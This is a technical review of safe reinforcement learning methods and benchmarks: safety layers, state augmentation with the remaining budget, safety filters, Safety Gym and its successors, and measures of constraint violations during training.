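An agent that learns about a limit only through penalties has to break it many times before learning to stay within it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with a safety layer that corrects each action before the agent carries it out. The layer is for systems with a measurable safety signal, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, that must stay within a limit C at every step.

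1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the program collects transitions by taking random actions. It records the signal before and after each action.
2. It trains a small neural network g to predict how the action changes the signal. The prediction for the next step is c(s) + g(s)ᵀa, where c(s) is the current signal and a is a list of numbers such as motor commands. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action.
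3. During learning, the policy proposes an action a₀. If the predicted signal is within the limit, the agent carries out a₀.
4. Otherwise, the layer replaces a₀ with the nearest action whose predicted signal is exactly C.

The linear model makes the last step a short formula:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)ᵀa₀ − C) / (g(s)ᵀg(s))) and a = a₀ − λ·g(s).

Suppose a cooling system is at 24 °C with a limit of 26 °C. It has two controls, with g = (2, 1), and the policy proposes the action (1, 1). The predicted temperature is 27 °C, which is 1 °C over the limit, so λ = 1/5 = 0.2. The corrected action is (0.6, 0.8), with a predicted temperature of 26 °C. This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but it applies to a single action and the program recomputes it at each step.

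Dalal and colleagues compared the layer with reward shaping, which gave the agent a fixed penalty for coming too close to a boundary. In two tasks the agent steered a ball after a moving target inside a bounded region, and in two others it flew a spaceship between walls to a target. They tested reward shaping with the penalty starting at six different distances from the boundary. They ran each setting ten times and counted violations in a test episode after every training episode.

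With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance, and the best distance varied by task. The agent with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on any task. It also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only agent that learned to reach the target. Part of this gain comes from the task design, because a violation ended the episode and cut short the search for the target. Dalal and colleagues also tried only one penalty size in each domain, so reward shaping might have done better with more tuning.

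The count of zero violations excludes those during pretraining. For each task, the program first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending when the agent crossed a boundary or ran out of time. Dalal and colleagues have in mind systems where the boundary is set well short of real danger and a cautious backup controller takes over when the agent reaches it. The pretraining data also had to be varied. When the program repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the layer protected the agent less well.

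The correction is exact only if the linear model is exact, at most one limit binds at a time, and some action satisfies that limit. Even then, it covers only the next step. A fast spaceship can reach a point where no thrust will stop it in time, so Dalal and colleagues started the corrections a small distance before each wall. Their approach relies on the agent being able to avoid dangers within one or a few steps.

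### Putting the remaining budget in the state

A limit on every episode requires the agent to keep track of its past costs. Suppose an episode consists of four trips in the two-route problem, each trip costs exactly its expected amount, and the budget is 8. A robot that takes the fast route with probability 0.25 on each trip has an average cost of 8 and an average reward of 28 per episode. But in 26 per cent of episodes it takes the fast route at least twice and exceeds the budget. A robot that takes exactly one fast trip per episode earns the same 28 and never exceeds the budget, but it has to keep track of whether it has already taken that trip.

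Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented" reinforcement learning, adds this information to the state. The agent observes the pair (s, z), where z is the remaining budget. Without discounting,

z_0 = d and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

The reward is unchanged as long as z, the agent's remaining budget, is at least zero. Once the agent exceeds its budget, the program replaces the reward for every later step with −n, where n is a large number.

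This method goes back to a single reward but keeps the budget. A reward that depends only on the robot's location and action is the same for a first fast trip and a second, but a reward that also depends on z can differ between them. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent, because only the environment has changed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also added a variable to the state, but they used the multiplier instead of the remaining budget.

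Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget in every episode with probability one, provided some policy can do so. As a finite penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value. The designer needs a cost for every step, but doesn't need a model of the environment or a safe fallback. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so the agent may still exceed the budget while learning, which Sootla and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

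On a pendulum task, Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and another standard algorithm, SAC, kept every test episode within the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. On Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes went over budget, and a few in which the agent was very cautious lowered the average reward. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 in the double-pendulum task reduced the number of costly episodes. Raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, probably because such large penalties cause numerical problems in training.

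When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid z from the agent in the same task, the agent left much of the budget unused and received less reward. Including z also lets the designer change the budget after training. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within new budgets more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

### Which penalty enforces which limit

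*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also adds the cost so far to the state, but varies the penalty. It shows that the form of the penalty determines which limit the agent learns to stay within. In the table, λ is the weight on the penalty and the budget is 25.

| Penalty on an episode over budget | If the cost is 26 | If the cost is 600 | Corresponding limit |
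|---|---|---|---|
| λ × total cost | 26λ | 600λ | Average cost or chance constraint if λ is large enough, every episode if λ is infinite |
| A fixed charge K | K | K | Chance constraint |
| λ × excess over the budget | λ | 575λ | Expected excess over the budget |

Jiang and colleagues call the last one a CVaR constraint. It is closely related to CVaR, whose formula includes expected excess, but the threshold here is the budget instead of the level at which the worst few per cent of episodes begin. In the 25-episode example, the expected excess is 575/25 = 23.

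For a penalty on total cost, they prove that the probability of exceeding the budget is at most δ whenever

λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe) / (δ·d).

R_free is the best expected reward with no limit, and R_safe is the best expected reward when every episode stays within budget. In the four-trip example these are 40 and 28, so for a 5 per cent limit the formula gives λ ≥ 12/(0.05 × 8) = 30. Any λ above 0.6 keeps every episode within budget, so the formula is safe but far too cautious here. A designer also rarely knows R_free and R_safe in advance.

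The results for the last two rows are equivalences, but they run from the penalty to the constraint. Each fixed penalty yields the best policy for some chance constraint, and the designer finds out afterwards which one. A designer who wants a limit of exactly 1 per cent has to search for the right penalty, and no penalty may reliably produce some percentages, for the same reason that no fixed weight reliably produced the 25 per cent mixture of routes.

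In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a high λ and lower it by 5 per cent whenever all recent episodes are within budget, down to a minimum. In a grid world with a budget of 2, the agent met the limit on average cost after about 1,000 episodes. They acknowledge that the starting value and minimum may need tuning for each environment.

### Safety filters during training

A safety filter also corrects actions, but it looks further ahead than the safety layer. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used one to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. At each step, the filter uses a model of the drone to search for a 20-step plan. The plan must stay within every limit despite errors in the model and end in a safe set of states, where a backup controller can keep the drone indefinitely. If the proposed action fits such a plan, the drone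 carries it out. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as possible to make it fit one.

The filter requires far more prior knowledge than the other methods: a model of the dynamics, a bound on the model's errors, a safe set and a backup controller. But its guarantee covers every step, including the first step of training, as long as the real errors stay within the bound and the drone starts in a state from which the filter can find a plan.

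Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made two further changes to training. They started episodes only in states where the filter could find a safe plan, and they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction,

α·‖a_proposed − a_applied‖².

This teaches the agent about danger before any harm occurs, and a larger correction gives a larger penalty. With all three changes, 0.22 per cent of training steps violated a limit. They attribute the remaining violations to softening the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Without the filter, 83 per cent of steps violated a limit with no penalty, and 67 per cent did with the best fixed penalty on violations. These rates are high partly because the permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure-of-eight path, so an agent that followed the path exactly would break the limits. They also tried the safety layer and CPO, but neither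 learned these tasks.

The filter made each training step about five times slower, but agents needed fewer steps to learn. Some agents also came to depend on the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

| Weight on corrections, α | Return with the filter | Return after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent relied on the filter to fly the drone when the penalty was light, and learned to fly without help when the penalty was heavier. Every agent still violated the limits once the filter was removed, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter in use after training.

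They also trained agents in a noisier simulation and then flew them on a real drone. The model's errors were larger in this case. To exclude outliers, they set the bound at less than half of the largest error. Between 2.7 and 11.9 per cent of training steps then violated the limits, compared with 14.3 and 47.7 per cent for two agents trained without the filter.

### Ending the episode at a violation

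The simplest safeguard is to stop the episode when the agent breaks a limit. If the warehouse robot had stopped as soon as its cost exceeded 25, the bad episode's total cost would have been 26 instead of 600. The designer needs a sensor that detects the violation and a safe way to stop. A drone in mid-air has no safe way to stop unless a backup controller can take over. Early termination limits the harm that follows a violation but does not prevent the violation.

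Stopping the episode at a violation also changes what the agent learns. The agent loses all its later rewards, which has the same effect as a Sauté penalty with n = 0. This discourages violations only if those rewards would have been positive. In Jiang and colleagues' grid world, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. If falling into a pit ended the episode, an agent that had not yet found the goal would lose fewer points by falling in early.

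Stopping episodes early also deprives the agent of experience. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this kept their unfiltered agents from learning the task at all, so they let those agents' episodes continue after a violation.

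## Safety Gym and later benchmarks

To compare these methods, researchers have to run them on the same tasks and score them the same way. Before 2019, most papers on safe exploration used their own tasks and scoring. That year, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that gave the field a common test. Later benchmarks reuse much of its design.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

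Safety Gym places one of three robots in a cluttered arena. Point slides on a flat plane, with one control for driving and one for turning. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so the agent has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so the agent has to learn how to walk as well as where to go.

Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot travels to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it pushes a box to a marked spot. The robot earns a reward for completing the task and smaller rewards for progress towards it.

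Five kinds of hazard can stand in the way.

| Hazard | Description | Unsafe event |
|---|---|---|
| Danger zone | A circle on the floor that does not block the robot | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that represents something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A large fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | A button that is not lit | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | Touching it |

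Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, which lets researchers check that an agent can learn the task. Level 1 has some hazards and level 2 has many more. Levels 1 and 2 together make 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a safe route.

At each step, the simulator outputs a cost for each kind of hazard and one overall cost, all separate from the reward. By default, each cost is a binary indicator of unsafe behavior.

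### Return, cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. The average return per episode shows how well the agent does its task, and the average total cost per episode shows whether it is within the budget. Researchers compare agents on both at the end of training. The third measure, the cost rate, is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps, so it includes harm the agent did while learning.

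A training run that met, on average, a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode would have a cost rate of 0.025. Over 10 million steps, that is still 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues call this choice of measure potentially controversial but give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A measure that counted only cost above the budget would ignore harm within the budget, although an unsafe step usually carries the same risk whether or not the budget has been exceeded. Dividing by the number of steps also lets researchers compare runs of different lengths, but in a very long run, harm that the agent did early on can have little effect on the rate.

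They also concede that the cost rate hides instability. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode has a cost rate of 0.025, and so does an agent that alternates between 0 and 50, which is far over budget half the time. An agent that incurs a cost of 100 per episode for the first quarter of training and none afterwards has the same cost rate too. To tell these agents apart, a researcher has to look at how cost changed during training.

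Their ranking puts every agent that meets the budget at the end of training above every agent that does not. Between two agents that meet it after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither ranks higher.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms with a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps. They trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million. They ran each algorithm three times in each environment, with a different random seed each time. The seed determines the run's random numbers, such as those that set the neural network's starting weights.

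Each score is divided by the score of unconstrained PPO so that scores can be averaged over environments. The violation column below shows the excess over the budget at the end of training, so 0 means the agent met the budget and 1 means it exceeded the budget by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
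| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods avoided about three quarters of the harm during training and nearly all of the final excess. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess.

The averages combine very different results for each robot. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's return with Point, 37 per cent with Car and 5 per cent with Doggo. For PPO-Lagrangian the figures were 35, 37 and 0 per cent. Without Doggo, the overall averages would rise from 0.33 to 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian and from 0.24 to 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian. With more hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian's return relative to PPO's also fell, from 51 per cent at level 1 to 15 per cent at level 2.

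The Lagrangian Doggo agents had violation scores of only about 0.02, but they accomplished almost nothing and so had little opportunity to hit anything. Unconstrained agents learned to control Doggo and earned high returns, and the Lagrangian methods could navigate safely with robots that did not have to learn to walk. The difficulty seems to be learning to walk and to navigate safely at the same time. One plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the multiplier rises before the robot walks well enough to earn much reward, so hardly moving becomes the best option.

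### The conflict over CPO

In Safety Gym, CPO exceeded its budget in nearly every environment, while the Lagrangian methods met theirs fairly reliably. This contradicts the original CPO paper, in which CPO kept closer to its budget than a Lagrangian method did. Joshua Achiam worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the algorithm is unlikely to explain the difference.

Ray and colleagues suggest that CPO's approximation errors matter more in Safety Gym because its environments are harder. They also left out cost shaping, the learned safety margin used in the original CPO experiments.

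Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, points to another possible cause, the random variation an agent adds to its actions to explore. An agent that keeps this noise at a constant level may keep bumping into things even after its policy has learned to avoid them. Gronauer reduced the noise steadily during training and turned it off for the final test. CPO then met the budget on 13 of 16 tasks without cost shaping, and exceeded it by 2, 5 and 21 per cent on the others. This does not establish that the noise was the cause, because the tasks were different and Gronauer reported only the best of nine settings for each task.

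In Gronauer's experiments, CPO also earned less return than TRPO-Lagrangian, averaging 35 per cent of the unconstrained return over the 16 tasks, compared with 48 per cent. TRPO-Lagrangian also met the budget on 13 of the tasks. In 2019, CPO had earned more than twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian, but much of that extra return probably came from exceeding the budget.

### What the 2019 experiment did not test

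The unconstrained agents in the 2019 experiment received no information about cost, so almost any way of penalising harm should reduce cost relative to them. The experiment did not include a third group trained with PPO on r − w·c for several fixed weights w, which would be needed to test whether a separate cost works better than a combined reward.

Ray and colleagues argue against fixed penalties, warning that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. They cite earlier papers that observed both problems. But the second problem closely resembles what happened to Doggo with an adjustable penalty. Without a fixed-penalty baseline, the results cannot show whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done better or worse.

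The experiment also merged all harms into one yes-or-no cost, which hides their number, kind and severity. If the robot enters a danger zone and knocks over a vase in the same step, the cost is 1, not 2. In the Button environments, an agent could use its whole budget pressing wrong buttons or hitting gremlins, and the published scores would be the same either way.

Because the 2019 experiment merged its costs into one, no algorithm had to meet several budgets at once. In theory, a large enough fixed weight on a single cost meets its budget, but with several costs, sometimes no choice of fixed weights meets all the budgets. The experiment therefore left out the case where separate budgets have the strongest theoretical advantage. It also tested only one budget value, 25, and later experiments found that changing the budget can change which algorithm does best.

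### Bullet-Safety-Gym and GUARD

Gronauer built Bullet-Safety-Gym on a free physics engine because Safety Gym depended on MuJoCo, which was then proprietary. It has four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and four tasks, which makes 16 environments. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for running down an avenue and incurs a cost for leaving it or going too fast.

The scores measure safety only at the end of training, so they give no information about harm during training. This suits a designer who trains an agent in simulation, where accidents do no damage, and then transfers it to a real robot.

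Slow-moving multipliers worked poorly on the Run tasks, because agents went far over budget within a few updates. On three of the four Run tasks, a second Lagrangian method finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the budget. Gronauer also found that no single combination of settings worked for every task. He recommends testing new algorithms over a range of settings, since comparing them under only one combination can be misleading.

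*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with robot arms, a drone, more legged robots, and tasks in which the robot must chase moving targets or keep them out of a protected area. New hazards called ghosts move slowly towards the robot, so it cannot stay safe by standing still. GUARD has 72 ready-made test environments. All its constrained algorithms build on TRPO, which makes it easier to attribute differences in results to how each one handles cost.

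Zhao and colleagues set the budget to zero, and CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty meeting it. Otherwise, the results resembled those from 2019. In a comparison of four environments, the Lagrangian methods were the safest but gave up a lot of reward with complex robots. CPO and PCPO earned nearly as much reward as an unconstrained agent but were less safe than the Lagrangian methods. Replacing stationary hazards with ghosts widened the difference in cost between some algorithms.

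The evidence is less clear for safety layers, which correct each action before the robot carries it out. Zhao and colleagues first say these layers reduce cost more than the other methods do, but then rank them last for safety in the four-environment comparison. The type of robot may explain part of this discrepancy. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which assumes that an action affects cost linearly, worked well for the drone and a three-jointed arm but greatly increased cost for the ant, whose movements are harder to predict.

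Neither benchmark added the missing baseline, since the unconstrained agents in both again learned from reward alone. Gronauer lists handling several costs at once as future work.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety-Gymnasium (2023) succeeded Safety Gym as the most widely used benchmark of this kind. It kept the navigation tasks and added speed limits for standard simulated running and swimming robots. The *On-Policy Algorithms* page in the manual for OmniSafe, a software library, gives scores for 16 constrained algorithms after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25.

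Under speed limits, PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on five of the six robots and earned between 41 and 73 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward across all six. A robot can obey a speed limit just by moving more slowly, which is probably easier to learn than steering around objects.

The Goal and Button tasks allow a rough comparison with the 2019 results. The table shows each algorithm's return as a percentage of PPO's, averaged over the eight environments that combine these tasks with the Point and Car robots.

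| Algorithm | Average return | Environments within budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 16% | 3 of 8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 2 of 8 |
| CPO | 27% | 0 of 8 |
| PPO with early termination | 33% | 8 of 8 |
| TRPO with early termination | 38% | 8 of 8 |

In 2019, with the Point and Car robots, PPO-Lagrangian earned 36 per cent of PPO's return, TRPO-Lagrangian 47 per cent and CPO 90 per cent. Those averages include the Push tasks, and the software and settings were different, so the lower figures do not show that the algorithms got worse, nor do they show any progress. Some costs were only slightly over budget, such as 25.1, but CPO's cost was between 29 and 49 in every environment.

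Of the 16 algorithms, only the two with early termination, which ends an episode when the agent uses up its budget, met the budget in all eight environments. They also had the highest average returns. But in five of the environments, each had a cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that every test episode ran until the cutoff ended it. The cutoff kept the cost down more than the policy did, so a robot without a cutoff might do much more harm.

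### CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) addressed slow simulation, a practical obstacle to reliable comparisons. They moved the whole simulation onto a graphics processor, which made it, at its peak, 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate it would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

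CRAX, released in June 2026, has eight tasks with three levels each. Some come from Safety-Gymnasium. In the new ones, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker avoids danger zones on a path, a six-legged "spider" walks with some feet off the ground, and an arm reaches for a target. Some costs now reflect severity, such as how far a foot goes into a danger zone. Each task still has a single budget for the sum of all its costs.

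CRAX also includes PPO with a fixed penalty, the baseline that was missing in 2019. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps with a budget of 25 and ten seeds. The table shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and level each algorithm won. An algorithm wins a combination if it earns the highest reward among the algorithms that stay within the budget.

| Algorithm | Within budget | Wins |
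|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty (weight 1) | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |

P3O increases a penalty while the agent is over budget. CRPO has no multiplier. It takes a step to improve reward when the agent is within budget and a step to reduce cost when it is over.

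No algorithm was both the safest and the most rewarding. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost budget on almost every task but rarely earned the highest reward. Counts of passed tasks can exaggerate small differences in cost, because an agent passes only if its cost is strictly below 25. The PID method, for example, failed four level 2 tasks with costs between 25.2 and 26.5.

Some agents met the cost budget without learning to do the task, as with Doggo in 2019. At the hardest level of the spider task, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all kept their cost below 2, but none earned a reward above 0.1. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 136.

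The same fixed penalty weight did not suit every task. At level 1, the humanoid with a speed limit had a cost of only 1, so the weight was heavier than it needed to be. When Point had to push a block, the same weight left the cost at 151. At the hardest level of the walker task, the agent with the fixed penalty earned about twice as much reward as any other agent within the budget. Tomilin and colleagues used only one weight in this comparison, so their results don't show how well a fixed penalty would do if the designer tuned it for each task.

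Measuring progress since 2019 is difficult because Tomilin and colleagues made the navigation tasks in CRAX harder and warn against comparing its scores with those from Safety-Gymnasium. Comparing each agent with unconstrained PPO gives a rough measure. In 2019, PPO-Lagrangian earned 35 per cent of PPO's return over the six Point environments. In CRAX, it earned 94 per cent on the easiest Goal task and 41 per cent on the easiest Push task. FOCOPS roughly matched PPO's return on both tasks, with costs of about 25, compared with PPO's costs of 100 on Goal and 228 on Push.

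Constrained agents can now do some easy tasks as well as unconstrained ones, and much more safely. Better algorithms explain only part of this improvement, since PPO-Lagrangian dates from 2019 and the CRAX agents trained for 50 times as many steps as the original Point agents. PPO-Lagrangian still performs poorly on harder levels, with its reward on the Goal task falling from 34 at level 1 to 17 at level 2 and 7 at level 3.

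The faster simulator also let Tomilin and colleagues check how much such rankings depend on settings and chance. They tightened PPO's limit on changes in an action's probability from 30 to 10 per cent, which raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest Push task from 25 to 81 at about the same cost. FOCOPS earned 50 with its standard settings, so a change unrelated to safety moved PPO-Lagrangian from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead of it.

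With three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used, the margin of error on a typical CRAX score was about 40 per cent of the average. It fell to 22 per cent with five seeds and shrank only slowly after that. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the margin looked smaller with three seeds than with twenty. The overall 2019 scores are more reliable because they average over 18 environments, but small differences between algorithms in a single environment could easily be due to chance.

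All these results come from agents that receive measurements such as positions, speeds and simulated lidar readings. CRAX can also give the agent camera images, which are closer to what many real robots receive. On the easiest Goal, Push and Circle tasks, every algorithm that Tomilin and colleagues tested earned less reward from images, and the constrained ones met the budget less reliably. On the other five tasks, no agent learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint.

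## Where in training the budget is exceeded

An agent that finishes training within its budget may have exceeded it in most of its earlier episodes. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often simulated cars exceeded their budget during training with PPO under three rules for setting the multiplier: the plain Lagrangian rule, PID control, and their own proposal, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). In the CarButton task, the car must press the right button while avoiding hazards, and in CarCircle it drives around a circular track.

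| Measured over all of training | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton: episodes over budget | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| CarButton: average cost | 84 | 69 | 34 |
| CarCircle: episodes over budget | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| CarCircle: average cost | 34 | 31 | 19 |

The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the threshold, which the published figures imply is 25. A policy with an average cost of 25 meets the budget but may still exceed it in about half of its episodes. On CarCircle, the plain method's average cost over training was 34, so it was over budget, although its violation rate of 46.7 per cent would not show this on its own. ADRC also averaged 34 over training on CarButton, so it was over budget there, though by much less than the other two methods.

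Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, running each combination five times. The rates had a spread of 13 to 20 percentage points between runs, so PID's apparent disadvantage on CarCircle could be chance. ADRC's lead on both tasks is larger than the spread.

### Long and short runs of harm

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It distinguishes one long scrape along a shelf from many brief touches, which neither a violation rate nor an average cost does.

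1. For each episode, the program finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divides it by the length of the episode.
2. It takes the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
3. It averages the batch values over one third of training. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues averaged only the highest tenth of the values, to focus on the worst behaviour.

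In a 50-step episode with eight unsafe steps, a single run of eight gives 8/50 = 0.16. Runs of three, three and two give 3/50 = 0.06, although the total cost is the same.

The measure can reverse a ranking by total cost. The table shows results for a task with a cost limit of 25, in which the Point robot earns reward by circling. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. WCSAC is a variant that limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

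| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in the first, middle and last third |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |
| WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| CPO | 0.05 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 |

SAC-Lagrangian caused about twice as much harm per step as TRPO-Lagrangian, but its unsafe stretches late in training were much shorter. Part of the difference in length may come from batch size. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the highest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. WCSAC is a fairer comparison with SAC-Lagrangian because it also collected one episode per batch. It had about half of SAC-Lagrangian's cost rate but three times its EMCC in the last third of training, so batch size does not fully explain the reversal. However, each figure is an average of only three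 training runs.

### Before the agent has experienced harm

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, conclude that no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it has further information. Such violations can occur at the start of training and again whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar part of the environment.

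The consecutive-cost figures support this for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which learn only from fresh data. When a one-legged robot had to hop under a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC fell from 0.85 in the first third of training to 0.46 in the second and 0.24 in the last. EMCC did not fall on every task, although Eckel and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across tasks. On a navigation task with the Point robot, for example, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.34 at the start and 0.39 at the end.

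Some algorithms are designed to take these risks. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) uses optimism, a standard way of making an agent explore. Its algorithm raises the estimate of an action's reward and lowers the estimate of its cost, both by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action. Rarely tried actions therefore look rewarding and safe, and the agent learns which ones are costly by taking them.

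### A multiplier that lags behind the policy

The multiplier takes time to rise after the agent experiences harm, so the agent is most likely to exceed the budget in the first rounds, as in the two-route cycle. It can also exceed the budget later if it suddenly learns a new skill, as when the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments learned to run.

Zhang and colleagues designed ADRC, which they took from control engineering, to reduce this delay. It has three parts.

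- A moving target replaces the fixed budget. It starts at the agent's current cost and approaches d smoothly. If the cost starts at C and is not yet changing, the target after t updates is d + (C − d)·(1 + k·t)·e^(−k·t), where k sets the speed. With a starting cost of 85, a budget of 25 and k = 0.1, the target is 69 after ten updates and 27 after fifty.
- An observer, which is a running calculation, estimates how much of the change in cost the multiplier does not account for. The rest could come from noise or from something new that the policy has learned.
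- The program sets the multiplier from the gap between the cost and the target, the rate at which that gap is changing, and the observer's estimate.

Written out in full, the rule is a PID formula applied to the moving target, plus a small correction for the target's curvature. The observer's speed determines how the coefficients relate to each other. Its advantage over ordinary PID must therefore come from the target and the coefficients.

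Zhang and colleagues tested this with PPO on a task in which a racing car drives to a goal. The plain method exceeded the budget in 84 per cent of episodes, PID in 79 per cent and ADRC in 33 per cent. ADRC's rate rose to 65 per cent without the moving target and to 54 per cent without the observer's gain. They argue that the moving target helps, even though it is above the budget, because demanding the full reduction at once makes the multiplier jump, and the cost then overshoots repeatedly.

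The method still needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for the observer's gain that is meant to replace trial and error, but the coefficient on the gap also affects the violation rate. On the same task, the rate was 20 per cent with a coefficient of 0.01, 33 per cent with 0.1 and 70 per cent with 1. All three rates are lower than PID's, but a poor choice of coefficient loses most of the improvement.

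### Oscillation around the budget

Lag also causes violations long after the agent has learned what is harmful, because the multiplier falls too far whenever the cost is under budget. Müller and colleagues showed this in small, randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward conflict with the constraint, since otherwise an agent can easily do well on both. The ordinary Lagrangian method kept breaking the limit for as long as they ran it, although its average over all episodes looked good.

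Raising the learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. This is consistent with the spring equation for the two-route problem, in which the size of the swings depends on the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's. A larger multiplier step gives smaller swings if the policy step stays the same, but Müller and colleagues' method uses one learning rate for both, so raising it leaves the ratio unchanged.

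### Errors in the cost critic

A well-chosen multiplier does not help if the cost critic is wrong about which actions cause harm. The risk is greatest when the policy moves into states where the critic has little data. This can happen at any point in training.

DDPG and TD3 store old experience and improve the policy by following the critic's estimates directly, so they depend heavily on the critic. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CarButton, both algorithms exceeded the budget in about 99 per cent or more of episodes, with average costs between 76 and 89, whether the multiplier followed the plain rule, PID or ADRC. Changing the rule made almost no difference, so the main problem was probably elsewhere. Critic error is a plausible candidate, but the experiment did not measure it.

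SAC-Lagrangian shows a similar pattern in the hopping task. Its EMCC rose from 0.61 to 0.97 over training, and it finished with a cost of 265 against a limit of 25. Eckel and colleagues attribute such increases to continued exploration of dangerous regions by algorithms with stored experience, but an inaccurate critic would produce the same figures. More direct evidence comes from the CPO experiments described earlier, where inflated estimates of distant costs led to unsafe steps.

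### Starting over the budget

An untrained policy may already exceed the budget, and a trust region slows the correction by limiting how much each update can change the policy. In the two-route problem, CPO needs eight updates to get within budget. The same kind of delay occurs if the designer tightens the budget partway through training.

How long recovery takes depends on the task. Wagner and colleagues found that agents with a budget of zero had to incur some cost to make any progress in learning. This cost was about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks and about 10 when the Point agent had to push a box, but well below 1 on tasks with speed limits or circular paths. They add that the cost also varies with the algorithm and its settings.

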